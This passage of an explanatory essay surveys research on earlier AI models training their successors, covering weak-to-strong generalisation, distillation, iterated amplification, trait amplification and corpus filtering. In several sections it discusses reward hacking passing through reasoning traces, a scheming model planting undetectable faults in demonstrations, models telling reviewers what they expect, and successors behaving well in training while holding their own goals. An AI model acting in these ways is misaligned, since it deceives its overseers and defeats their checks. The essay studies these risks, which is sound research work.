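The obvious objection is that companies select these traces because they led to right answers. On this view, most of the data is just mathematics and code, and only a small part expresses a model's values. The objection also assumes that the company chose that part deliberately, keeps track of it and can easily replace it.

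Forethought's reply relies partly on an experiment with reward hacking. Researchers told a model to look for special-case tricks. They kept only the attempts in which it had not cheated, removed the instruction and trained another model on the reasoning. That model still became more inclined to cheat. Forethought thinks this probably happened because the first model had considered cheating in its reasoning. Checking outcomes would not catch this, but reading the reasoning might, at least where the model considers cheating explicitly.

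According to one theory of how language models learn, training a model to give a certain reply teaches it to be the sort of character who would give that reply. A successor may be trained on a large amount of its predecessor's reasoning, so some resemblance would be natural. It could also pick up traits from public writing, because its pretraining data includes what people have said online about its predecessors by name.

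Forethought is unsure how strong this inertia is. It expects that companies can change a narrow, noticeable habit just by adding training data against it, but that more abstract attitudes and goals could take much longer to change. A developer who counts on this persistence to pass on the earlier model's honesty has to accept that it may pass on the model's faults too.

### What filtering can remove

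Developers can also use distillation to avoid passing on bad traits. In Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, Ryan Greenblatt considers a powerful model that its developer suspects is seriously misaligned. The developer takes a weaker model that it trusts, perhaps the base model from before reinforcement learning, and trains it to imitate the powerful one on carefully chosen tasks. The aim is to recover the powerful model's skills without its misalignment.

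Training a successor to imitate an earlier model gives the developer control over the data. Suppose reinforcement learning made a model capable but also taught it to cheat, and the developer fears that this has led to scheming, meaning that the model secretly works against its developers. The developer might not have been able to remove all the cheating during the original training, because many useful attempts involved some, and because training would have reinforced whatever cheating the developer's filter missed. Once the capable model exists, the developer can have it produce new demonstrations on tasks where it behaves well, and discard any bad ones. Imitation costs far less than the original reinforcement learning, so the developer can also try several times.

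Greenblatt gives several reasons why the problem might survive:

- **Subtle bad examples.** Some demonstrations may contain faults that neither people nor AI reviewers can detect. A scheming model might even plant them.
- **Reconstruction.** Harmless demonstrations may still reveal enough about the model behind them for the student to develop a similar internal structure, along with its misalignment. Subliminal learning is a small-scale example of something similar.
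- **An underlying cause.** If training any sufficiently capable model tends to produce a schemer, clean data will not prevent it.

When an earlier model teaches its successor, the situation is reversed, because the developer trusts the teacher, at least provisionally, and the student will be more capable. A weaker teacher is less able to plant faults that reviewers would miss. A new base model also makes reconstruction harder, though Tang and colleagues' results show that it is still possible. The underlying cause of such flaws is a greater worry than in Greenblatt's case. His student learns its skills by imitation and may need little or no reinforcement learning afterwards, whereas a successor needs a great deal of it to surpass its teacher. If reinforcement learning produces cheating or scheming, the successor could develop either one even if it inherited no flaws from its teacher.

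Greenblatt also suggests questioning the student while it learns, because it may recognise sabotage in a demonstration before it becomes misaligned enough to lie about it. The developer could leave the most suspect material until late in training and keep asking the student what is wrong with it. A successor might be well suited to this, because it may soon understand its teacher's work better than the teacher does. Its answers would still need checking, since a model can learn to say what it expects a human reviewer to believe.

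## What happens when each generation trains the next?

Most weak-to-strong experiments stop once one teacher has trained one student. If a developer uses every new model to train the next, each student becomes a teacher, a process known as bootstrapping. The hope is that people could align a model slightly more capable than themselves, which would help to align a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a model that people could not supervise directly. Errors and bad habits could build up along the chain as well as gains.

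### Iterated distillation and amplification

Burns and colleagues credit the idea to several people, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who developed a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the method and try it on small problems. They had in mind tasks too large for one person to do or to judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Each round has four steps:

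1. A person takes a question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that final answer directly.

The first three steps are the amplification, because the person and the copies together can answer questions that neither could answer alone. The last step is the distillation. At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use it to help answer slightly harder ones. If the person always splits a question in two, the model imitates one person after one round, a team of three after two rounds, and a team of 2ⁿ − 1 after n rounds. Ten rounds would give a team of 1,023.

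*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the method, compares it to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. In that program, a neural network suggests moves, a slow search uses the network to look ahead and find better ones, and the network then trains to predict the search's choices. The rules of Go determine who has won, but nothing comparable determines whether an answer about economic policy is good. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep a person in every round, whose choices about how to split questions and combine answers convey what counts as a good answer.

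They tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned almost as fast as it did from correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. The experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

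A plain weak-to-strong chain leaves out the amplification used in Christiano's method. Amplification makes the training signal better than anything the model could produce alone, so a model that copies the signal perfectly has improved. Without it, perfect copying at every step would leave the last model no better than the first. A plain chain also involves a person only at the start, so nobody restates the standard later.

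Jan Leike, who co-wrote the original weak-to-strong study at OpenAI, calls relying on generalisation without any ground truth a "leap of faith". If each model simply trains the next, the chain relies on such generalisation at every step. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike suggests ways to add oversight. For example, people could compare replies with help from an AI assistant, and a stronger model could then learn from their judgements. His rough guess was that two or three rounds of assisted supervision might be enough for a model with 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one.

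### When small steps beat one large step

Burns and colleagues tested a chain of models on chess puzzles. The weakest model taught a larger one, which taught a third, which taught the largest. When the weakest model taught the students directly, their accuracy levelled off as the gap between teacher and student grew. With the chain, accuracy kept rising, and the largest students gained the most. In preliminary experiments, however, chains brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

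The researchers' explanation is that chess was the only task on which PGR fell as the gap widened. To see why this matters, suppose a teacher scores 60%, and three successively larger models could reach 70%, 80% and 90% if trained on correct labels.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | One leap to the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGR of 0.7 for small steps and 0.3 for the leap | 67% | 76% | 86% | 69% |
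| PGR of 0.4 for small steps and 0.7 for the leap | 64% | 70% | 78% | 81% |

The top row resembles chess. The bottom row resembles the language tasks, where a chain swaps one good step for several mediocre ones.

Reward modelling is harder to explain, because PGR was about the same at every gap. If PGR were always 0.1, the chain in the example would still score higher, at 66% against 63%. But this calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model trained on weak labels teaches as well as a model with the same score that was trained on correct ones. Any error that survives one student's training is one that a strong pretrained model can represent, so the next student can probably copy it too.

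A more recent test supports this doubt. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, built chains of Qwen2.5 models for mathematics. They used reinforcement learning only on the smallest model, which had 0.5 billion parameters. That model taught a larger one by on-policy distillation, and the best version of each student then taught the next. Five chains used ordinary on-policy distillation, and three used a method that transfers only the change produced by reinforcement learning. All eight did worse than having the smallest model teach the final student directly. With ordinary distillation, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 76.8% through the chain and 77.7% when the smallest model taught it directly, while the 3-billion-parameter student reached 60.4% and 61.4%.

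These differences are small, but they show that a better model can be a worse teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the chain scored 53.0% and the model that taught it scored 39.8%, yet the 3-billion-parameter student learned more from the weaker one. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern outside the chains. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 73.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher that scored 66.0% partway through its reinforcement learning, and 77.5% with a fully trained 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 63.6%.

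A likely reason is that more of a larger model's score comes from pretraining, which the student has also had. The student lacks only what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning. In these chains, only the smallest model was trained with reinforcement learning, and each later teacher could pass on only what it had retained from the previous step. A developer's real generations differ because each model normally has its own reinforcement learning before it teaches the next. Bao and colleagues also found that direct reinforcement learning on the student worked better than any weak teacher, so the main advantage of their method is that one small expert can teach a whole family of models.

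### Correcting the labels between steps

A chain does better if something improves the training signal in every round. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built a chain of chess models that went from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In each round, a trust function selected the labels that the current teacher had probably got right, and the student trained only on those. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each student solved.

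| Training | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the 0.6B model, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One step from the 0.6B model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

With filtering, the chain's advantage over a single step grew from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. Without filtering, the advantage was 3.1 points for the smallest of these students and at most 1 point for the others. A single filtered step from an 8-billion-parameter teacher brought the largest student to 46.1%, which was also below the filtered chain's result.

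The filter partly serves the purpose of amplification, because it makes the training signal more accurate than the teacher's own answers. However, it requires problems with known solutions, whereas Christiano's method requires a person who can split up a problem. The researchers trained the trust functions on puzzles with known solutions, and they chose chess for the chain because it has enough of these puzzles for several rounds.

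### Whether traits grow along the chain

Alignment, as well as accuracy, can change from round to round. One condition in Cotra's summary is that both amplification and distillation preserve alignment every time. If each generation kept 95% of its predecessor's good conduct and nothing restored the rest, only 77% would remain after five generations. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more hopeful possibility, in which early AI systems work on improving their own alignment and wisdom, so they need to start out good enough but not perfect. Bao and colleagues warn that a chain could magnify a teacher's defects even as its students' test scores rise, though they did not measure this.

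*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* directly tests whether traits grow. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of one of seven traits: misalignment, sycophancy, misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive manner they called "bliss", and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

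The experiments used three kinds of training. In two of them, each model imitated its predecessor's writing, either replies to people asking for advice or free-form documents like those in pretraining data. The third was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The latest model wrote the preferred replies, and the original model wrote the rejected ones.

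| Training in each round | Where each round starts | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating replies | The original assistant | The trait persists or fades |
| Imitating documents | The original base model | The trait persists or fades; it grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO | The latest model | The trait often grows, sometimes to an extreme |
| DPO | The original model | The trait mostly persists or fades |

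When imitation did amplify a trait, small changes to the setup often removed the effect. Superstitious optimism grew in one series that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. For both superstitious optimism and sycophancy, the researchers took a series in which the trait had grown and repeated it ten times from the same first model, changing only the random choices in later rounds. Superstitious optimism grew in none of the repeats, and sycophancy grew in five. When the researchers retrained the first model as well, neither trait grew again. More data made traits last longer without making them stronger, and bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds in some series.

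Amplified models also tended to write badly. One very superstitious model eventually produced little except lucky emojis, a failure any developer would notice. DPO was more worrying because the trait grew while the models' replies often still seemed coherent to the judge, although the sentences became much shorter.

The difference between the two versions of DPO shows why the trait grows. A model that starts each round where the last one finished moves further from the original every time, while a model that starts afresh can only copy its predecessor and loses some of the trait in doing so. The continuous version resembles the way a company might keep updating a deployed assistant on its users' preferences. If users reliably favour agreeable replies, each update could make the assistant more sycophantic. The researchers suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build directly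 on one another.

The results are harder to apply to a newly pretrained successor. Every fresh start in these experiments used the same base model, which lacked the trait, so each round had a chance to weaken the trait. A real successor's base model differs from its predecessor's and is usually larger. It might pick up a faint trait from fewer examples, or its new starting parameters might block the part of the trait that is passed on through subliminal learning. Its pretraining data may also include many conversations with its predecessor, which would give it some of the trait from the start. The experiments did not test these possibilities.

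The measurements were also coarse, with only 12 questions per trait and a threshold that could miss a slow drift of a point or two per round. Earlier research cited in the paper found that a political bias did grow when GPT-2 was repeatedly trained on articles it had generated.

### Filtering the same corpus again and again

A model can also shape its successors by filtering their training data. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes doing this repeatedly with the pretraining corpus. A developer trains a model on the whole corpus and has it score every document against a written constitution. The developer then removes the documents judged too harmful, trains a new model on the rest, and has that model filter the corpus again. Young mentions reports that Meta used Llama 2 to filter the training data for Llama 3, which would be one round of this process.

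Filtering only removes documents, so each round either shrinks the corpus or leaves it unchanged. Because the corpus is finite, it cannot shrink forever. The process eventually reaches a fixed point, a corpus from which the model trained on it removes nothing.

This result guarantees consistency but not quality. A model that approved everything would reach a fixed point immediately, with all the harmful text still in the corpus. A model that rejected everything would reach one after a single round, with an empty corpus. Young acknowledges that a flawed constitution would lead to a flawed fixed point.

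Young also calculates how quickly harmful text would disappear. If each round removes a share p of what remains, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 50%, three rounds leave 12.5% of the harmful documents. Young presents this as a weak assumption because the filter never has to improve, but each new model must still catch documents that the previous one missed. If it judged every document as its predecessor had, the second round would remove nothing. Young expects new models to catch more because harmful text should stand out when it is rare in the training corpus, but also considers that a model might need to have seen harmful text to recognise it. Young reports no experiments on this question, and none has settled it.

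How much the filter reduces the model's abilities depends on how many documents are both useful and harmful, such as some chemistry texts. If these dual-use documents make up 2% of all useful documents and the filter removes 90% of harmful ones, Young's formula gives a loss of at most 1.8% of the useful documents. The formula holds only if the filter removes no harmless documents and removes dual-use documents at no higher a rate than other harmful ones.

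A biased filter would break that condition, and its bias could compound. For example, a model might mistake frank medical advice about drug use for encouragement and remove 10% of it. If every later model did the same, 59% of the advice would remain after five rounds. But each new model would have been trained on less of this advice and might flag more of what remained. If the share removed rose by five percentage points each round, from 10% to 30%, only 32% would remain. No later model could correct the mistake, because the rule that guarantees a fixed point also prevents removed documents from being restored.

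Young suggests a gentler version that changes how often a document appears in training instead of deleting it. The model compares documents in pairs, and each document's weight is multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins. Small preferences still compound over repeated rounds. If one kind of document wins 55% of its comparisons in every round and another wins 45%, the first kind's weight relative to the second's will grow more than sevenfold in ten rounds.

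Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that their trust filter could likewise amplify a teacher's biases. In chess, known solutions can expose such a bias, but a pretraining corpus has no answer key. People can read the corpus, however, and Young proposes that they check a random sample of the final version, which is much easier than inspecting a model's internal workings. Reviewers could still miss dangers that arise only when documents are combined, such as a chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a guide to logistics. They also could not tell from the sample that the medical advice had gone missing, so they would need to sample the rejected documents from every round as well.

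## Where does the analogy hold, and where does it break?

A developer can check a chain of chess models against known solutions, and people can read a sample of a filtered corpus. Burns and colleagues designed their experiments for a harder case, in which nobody can reliably check the student's work. They regarded the set-up as an imperfect analogy and named two differences that probably make its results too optimistic. Future models may copy their supervisors more easily, and their abilities may be harder to bring out.

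Several other differences matter too. Some have one effect when an earlier model trains its successor and another when people supervise a superhuman model.

| Difference from the laboratory | As a guide to an earlier model training its successor, the experiments are | As a guide to people supervising a superhuman model, they are |
|---|---|---|
| The student can copy its teacher more easily | Too hopeful about ability, less so about conduct | Too hopeful |
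| Pretraining may not have demonstrated the ability | Fair for abilities from pretraining, too hopeful for those from reinforcement learning | Too hopeful |
| The gap has a different size | Mostly too gloomy | Fair for a moderately superhuman model, too hopeful beyond that |
| The teacher makes different kinds of mistake | Somewhat too hopeful | Hard to say |
| The teacher learned from imperfect feedback | Too hopeful | Too hopeful, though less so on what people want |
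| The task may have no right answer | Too hopeful | Too hopeful |
| The student may have goals of its own | Fair at first, too hopeful later | Too hopeful |

### How easily the student can copy

Imitation saliency is how easily a student can represent, and so copy, its teacher's errors. Language models learn to predict human writing, so future models should be very good at predicting what a person would think or say, including that person's mistakes. If a reviewer asked such a model whether some code was safe, it might give the answer the reviewer would have reached alone, even if it had found a flaw the reviewer would miss. The students in OpenAI's experiments had no comparable training in predicting their teachers, which were small language models. The larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but superhuman models may not follow that trend.

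Special training methods may not solve the problem. When Burns and colleagues included the teacher's answer in each question, naive fine-tuning lost nearly all its benefit. The confidence loss did little better, with its average PGR falling from about 0.8 to 0.046, although it still helped on several tasks. They also built a teacher whose errors the student could reproduce exactly, then flipped some of its labels at random. The student filtered out the random errors but reproduced the teacher's original ones, and finished about as accurate as the teacher had been before the flips. A supervisor's random mistakes may therefore do less harm than a consistent misconception.

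Demski gives a reason to expect that new models will easily learn to copy their predecessors. The usual informal explanation of weak-to-strong generalisation is that fine-tuning on weak labels makes the student act like the closest match in its pretraining data, and that this works because the closest match is a competent, well-meaning person. But if the pretraining data contain a lot of the teacher's text, the closest match may be the teacher. Demski's example is a GPT-4 base model whose pretraining data include a significant amount of output from the fine-tuned GPT-2 that later supervises it. New models may often be in this position, because people post earlier models' replies online and developers use earlier models to write pretraining text.

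When the aim is ability, it is a disadvantage if the successor easily copies the earlier model. Easy copying could be useful for conduct, but the successor would pick up bad habits as easily as good standards.

### Abilities that pretraining never demonstrated

Pretraining leakage occurs when the pretraining data contains examples of a task being done better than the weak teacher does it. One of OpenAI's datasets consists of simple science questions, and the students had very probably been trained on similar questions with correct answers, so they may have needed the teacher only to show them which task to do. A superhuman model could not have been pretrained on human examples of its best work, because no person has produced any. It might have learned to do that work through reinforcement learning, for example, and Burns and colleagues suspect that such abilities are harder to elicit. They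 also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, which is one reason they concentrated on fine-tuning.

The researchers partly addressed this with an image experiment, in which they trained classifiers built on two DINO models of different designs, using labels from AlexNet. DINO models learn from unlabelled images, so their pretraining data contained no correct classifications.

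| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out an ability that the student has never seen anyone demonstrate. But people can recognise the objects in photographs, and an image model may learn to tell many of them apart because they look different. The experiment does not show whether a weak teacher could bring out an ability that no person has, or one that came from reinforcement learning.

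Some preparation in pretraining seems necessary for a student to outperform its teacher. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments whose students were 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 versions of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. The teachers were models of about 1 billion parameters from the same families, and the task was to predict which of two replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students from early in pretraining, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not outperform their teachers. Later versions did, and their accuracy rose before levelling off.

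A student's performance depended closely on how accurately a linear probe could read the right answers from its activations beforehand. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance. This relationship is partly a result of the design, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on frozen activations. Even so, the probe's accuracy predicted success better than the model's general skill at predicting text did.

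Yao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They model a concept as a direction in d-dimensional space, and the student has to turn its own direction towards it. The overlap between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A random starting direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√d with the right one, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000. If the concept is hard enough, a student that starts with so little overlap learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Pretraining can bring the student close enough for the weak teacher's labels to pull it nearer, until the teacher's bias prevents further progress. In simulations, students that began with an overlap of 0.7 soon outperformed their teacher, while one that began at 0.1 never did.

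Like the strong model in the experiments, a real successor is pretrained on a great deal of human work, so the experiments are a fair guide to eliciting what it learned in pretraining. They are less reliable for abilities that first appear during reinforcement learning, because its pretraining data and its teacher may never have demonstrated them. This matters less in mathematics and code, where the developer can check the successor's answers with a program instead of relying on the earlier model.

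### The size of the gap

OpenAI's headline results used a GPT-2-level model to teach GPT-4, a much wider gap than a developer would face between one release and the next. Results at such wide gaps can understate how well a successor would perform, because a teacher closer to the student's ability leaves less of a gap to recover. Suppose a student could score 90% if trained on correct labels. With a teacher that scores 60%, the student would score 75% if it recovered half the gap. A teacher from the previous generation might score 85%, so the student would do better even if it only matched that teacher. In the experiments, training was also steadier at small gaps, although students copied a larger share of their teachers' errors.

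Carlsmith (2025), in the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, also sees an advantage in small capability gaps. A developer could use the latest generation it trusts to evaluate a slightly more capable one. Checking work is often easier than producing it, and the developer could run many copies of the evaluator, give it more time or divide the task into parts. Carlsmith is much less sure that this would work across a large gap, and asks whether a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate string theory research. With bootstrapping, the gaps can stay small because each generation only has to help align the next.

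The gap between people and a superhuman model could be any size, but Burns and colleagues assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. In their example, the gap is at most about 10,000-fold in effective compute, well within the range they tested. If the real gap is much wider, their results probably overstate how well the method would work, because a strong enough student should eventually learn to mimic its teacher.

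### Different kinds of mistake

Small language models often make mistakes because they lack knowledge or can't follow a complicated passage. People also make mistakes because they are tired, hurried or impressed by a fluent answer. The kind of mistake can matter even when the number of mistakes is the same. When Burns and colleagues mislabelled the longest questions, for example, the student models learned those errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors.

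It is hard to say whether human errors would be easier or harder to overcome than a small model's. Random mistakes should largely cancel out, but a model trained on human writing may already have learned many of the consistent ones. Burns and colleagues suggest studying the patterns of human errors directly.

An earlier model is likely to share more mistakes with its successor than a person would, which tends to reduce the successor's gain. Shared mistakes may also make the earlier model a lenient judge of its successor. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers to difficult questions were right, without showing them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions,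 answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

All nine judge models favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If this also holds between generations, an earlier model will tend to overlook the errors it shares with its successor. Giving the successor a different architecture might not prevent this, because a preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that such a change may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

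### Where the teacher's standards came from

Most of the weak teacher models in OpenAI's experiments learned from ground truth, so their errors came mainly from limited ability. A stronger student has a good chance of avoiding such errors because it understands the task better. An earlier model's conduct, however, comes from imperfect human and AI feedback. If the people who rated its replies preferred confident answers to accurate ones, the model may have learned this mistaken standard perfectly. A more capable successor would have no particular reason to reject the standard and might even apply it more consistently.

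Carlsmith warns that a developer who unknowingly rewards a model for lying or cheating may give it motives that lead to dangerous behaviour elsewhere. But researchers do not yet know which flaws in training lead to which dangers, and a model that learns to cheat on its tasks will not necessarily try to take over the world.

People's judgements are imperfect too, though people are still the best authority on what they want. They can also investigate a case before labelling it, whereas the laboratory teachers gave each answer without questioning the student or using tools. A developer can let an earlier model question the student and use tools, and people can use AI assistance. In this respect, the experiments may underestimate what a weak supervisor can achieve.

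### Tasks without a right answer

The experiments measured success against known correct answers, which often don't exist for questions of good conduct. Suppose a user asks for an honest opinion of a novel they spent ten years writing. Thoughtful people would disagree about how blunt the reply should be. If a successor is blunter than the earlier model, there is no correct label to show whether it has better judgement or has lost a kindness that its developer valued.

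Burns and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by choosing narrower aims, such as recognising false statements or security flaws in code. They assume that developers can make an AI alignment researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling deep questions about human values. They also assume a superhuman model will have a natural concept of something like honesty, and will extend it to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood as much as the model does. They acknowledge that these assumptions may be false.

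Laboratory data are also tidier than real data. OpenAI's language datasets had equal numbers of yes and no answers, and the confidence loss relied on this balance. Canavan and colleagues found that related methods sometimes did worse on unbalanced data. They argue that tests on idealised datasets may have made these methods look better than they are.

A classifier that does well on a test may still be a poor guide for training, because reinforcement learning would also encourage any behaviour that the classifier scores highly by mistake. Burns and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when used this way.

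### A student with a stake in the outcome

The students in OpenAI's experiments were base models, which don't appear to care how training changes them. Burns and colleagues assume that future base models will be highly capable but still lack long-term goals. If so, the experiments are a reasonable match for the start of a successor's post-training. After extensive reinforcement learning, though, a successor might have its own goals, and might behave well in training without having adopted its teacher's standards. The experiments would then overstate how well weak supervision works, whether the teacher was a person or an earlier model.

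### Beyond what anyone can check

Despite these differences, the experiments are practical because researchers can run them quickly on any pair of models and on many tasks, without human labellers. Researchers can also make the set-up more realistic one step at a time. For example, Burns and colleagues suggest having children aged about eight or nine supervise the strongest models, to see whether human errors produce similar results.

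"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that methods should be useful with current models, because research that never helps in practice may be on the wrong track. One milestone it proposes is aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions with only GPT-3-level supervision. Using an earlier model to train its successor is a similar practical test.

Models already outperform people on some tasks that have correct answers. One is guessing a blogger's gender, which Wen and colleagues successfully trained a model to do using its own labels. They describe their method as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation that ignores the weak supervision. Leakage may have helped the model, though, because many bloggers mention their gender in their posts.

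Sceptics mainly worry that success on tasks people can check may not carry over to tasks they can't. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the alignment problem. When people can see that a model has misbehaved, they can change its training and check whether the change worked. A system smarter than its overseers may do things too complex for them to understand, with faults too subtle for them to catch. In November 2025, Hubinger thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly, but models have become much more capable since then.

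Burns and colleagues found that training a model on easy chess puzzles can improve its performance on slightly harder puzzles but not on much harder ones. They trained models on correct solutions to puzzles with a maximum difficulty rating of between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did about as well as without the training, or slightly worse. Results on language tasks were more encouraging, and large models trained only on easy examples often performed well.

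Hubinger nevertheless wants more laboratory work. Researchers can build "model organisms", models with a deliberately created flaw, and practise detecting and correcting a flaw they already know is there. Hubinger also calls for a science of generalisation that would use cases people can check to predict behaviour in cases they can't. Developers may eventually need to trust a training procedure without being able to reliably evaluate the model it produces, and the best evidence for the procedure would probably come from tests on model organisms.

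Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer can test how a model behaves when it has no real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, but can't safely test what the model would do with a genuine chance to seize control, because a failure might be impossible to reverse.

Not every untested situation is worrying. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a developer wants a model not to press a certain button, but has never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The developer could train the model with other people, test it with fans of several other teams and reasonably expect the same behaviour with Dolphins fans, because the groups of fans are so similar. But a real chance to seize power may be unlike anything the developer can test safely.

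Carlsmith expects the effects of making a model more capable to be harder to predict than the effects of giving it a new opportunity. Similarly, it is harder to predict what a kind, honest person would do with a chance to get away with murder and theft if they were first given an intelligence-enhancing drug. Carlsmith therefore recommends making a model more capable only while it has no dangerous opportunities, then testing it thoroughly before it gets any.

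Each new generation of models is more capable than the last, so an earlier model's good record isn't enough to show that its successor is safe. The developer can still test the successor in safe situations and study how well good conduct survived earlier increases in capability. Carlsmith thinks some uncertainty may always remain, but points out that people would face much the same problem if they tried to make a trusted human far more intelligent.

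## What does a high score in such an experiment show?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a PGR of 0.97 on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On a similar task in OpenAI's original experiments, naive fine-tuning had recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The new score might suggest that researchers have nearly solved the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain how a team of AI agents achieved that score and how well the agents' methods worked elsewhere.

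### Nine agents and one score

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was the newer Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the two models was large, the teacher did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours. They prepared three tasks with two possible answers each, which were choosing the better chat reply, checking a mathematics solution and checking a program. Every test included questions from the same source as the training data and others that were harder or came from elsewhere.

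The human result mentioned earlier, a PGR of 0.23, came from seven days' work on the chat task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and a broad direction to explore, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, shared findings and code, and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, their best method reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

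The broad directions made a large difference. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although according to Anthropic they still achieved almost three times the human result. A fixed workflow also slowed them down, because they could not try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

### Correcting labels with the student's own opinion

One of the agents' more successful methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be right and trains the student on the corrected labels. It works as follows:

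1. The student, before any training, says which of two replies is better. It answers several times, with different wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders. The average gives its opinion, and the spread indicates how stable that opinion is.
2. The method estimates how often the teacher mislabels comparisons of each kind. It judges this from the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the student's opinion, and whether the two agree. It uses no correct labels, and looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher actually gave.
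3. Bayes' rule combines the student's opinion with the teacher's label to give a new probability for each answer. The method softens the probabilities it is unsure about.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's error rates, and the last two steps run again.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On comparisons like this one, the teacher is thought to choose B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The new probability for A is

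(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 57%

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher were more reliable, choosing B only 10% of the time when A is better and 90% when B is, the result would be 21% and the teacher's choice would stand. OpenAI's confidence loss also mixes the two opinions, but it gives the student's answer the same weight on every question. Neither method has a good way to correct a mistake that teacher and student share.

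Other successful methods also relied on what the student already knew. One reached a PGR of 0.75 by keeping the half of the weak labels that best fitted the student's internal representation of the replies. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed such methods, and a developer would welcome any that worked. But because these methods draw on the student's prior knowledge, a high PGR does not show how much the student learned from the teacher. To find out, researchers could run the same method with random labels instead of the teacher's and see how far the score falls.

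### Other tasks and a production model

The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to mathematics and code. They allowed changes to settings, such as the learning rate, but not to the methods themselves. The best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The best human-tuned method had scored about half as much on code. The second-best method achieved 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It depended heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

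The researchers also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems and its data on which replies people find helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points, within random variation. The base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student had given A a 51% chance instead of 70%, the new probability would have been 37%, and the teacher's mistake would not have been corrected.

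Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's real preferences. They asked only for an immediate choice between A and B, and letting the model reason first might have produced clearer preferences. The trial therefore doesn't rule out success at larger scale, but it shows that a method can score well on one pair of models because of something particular to that pair.

### Searching for a high score

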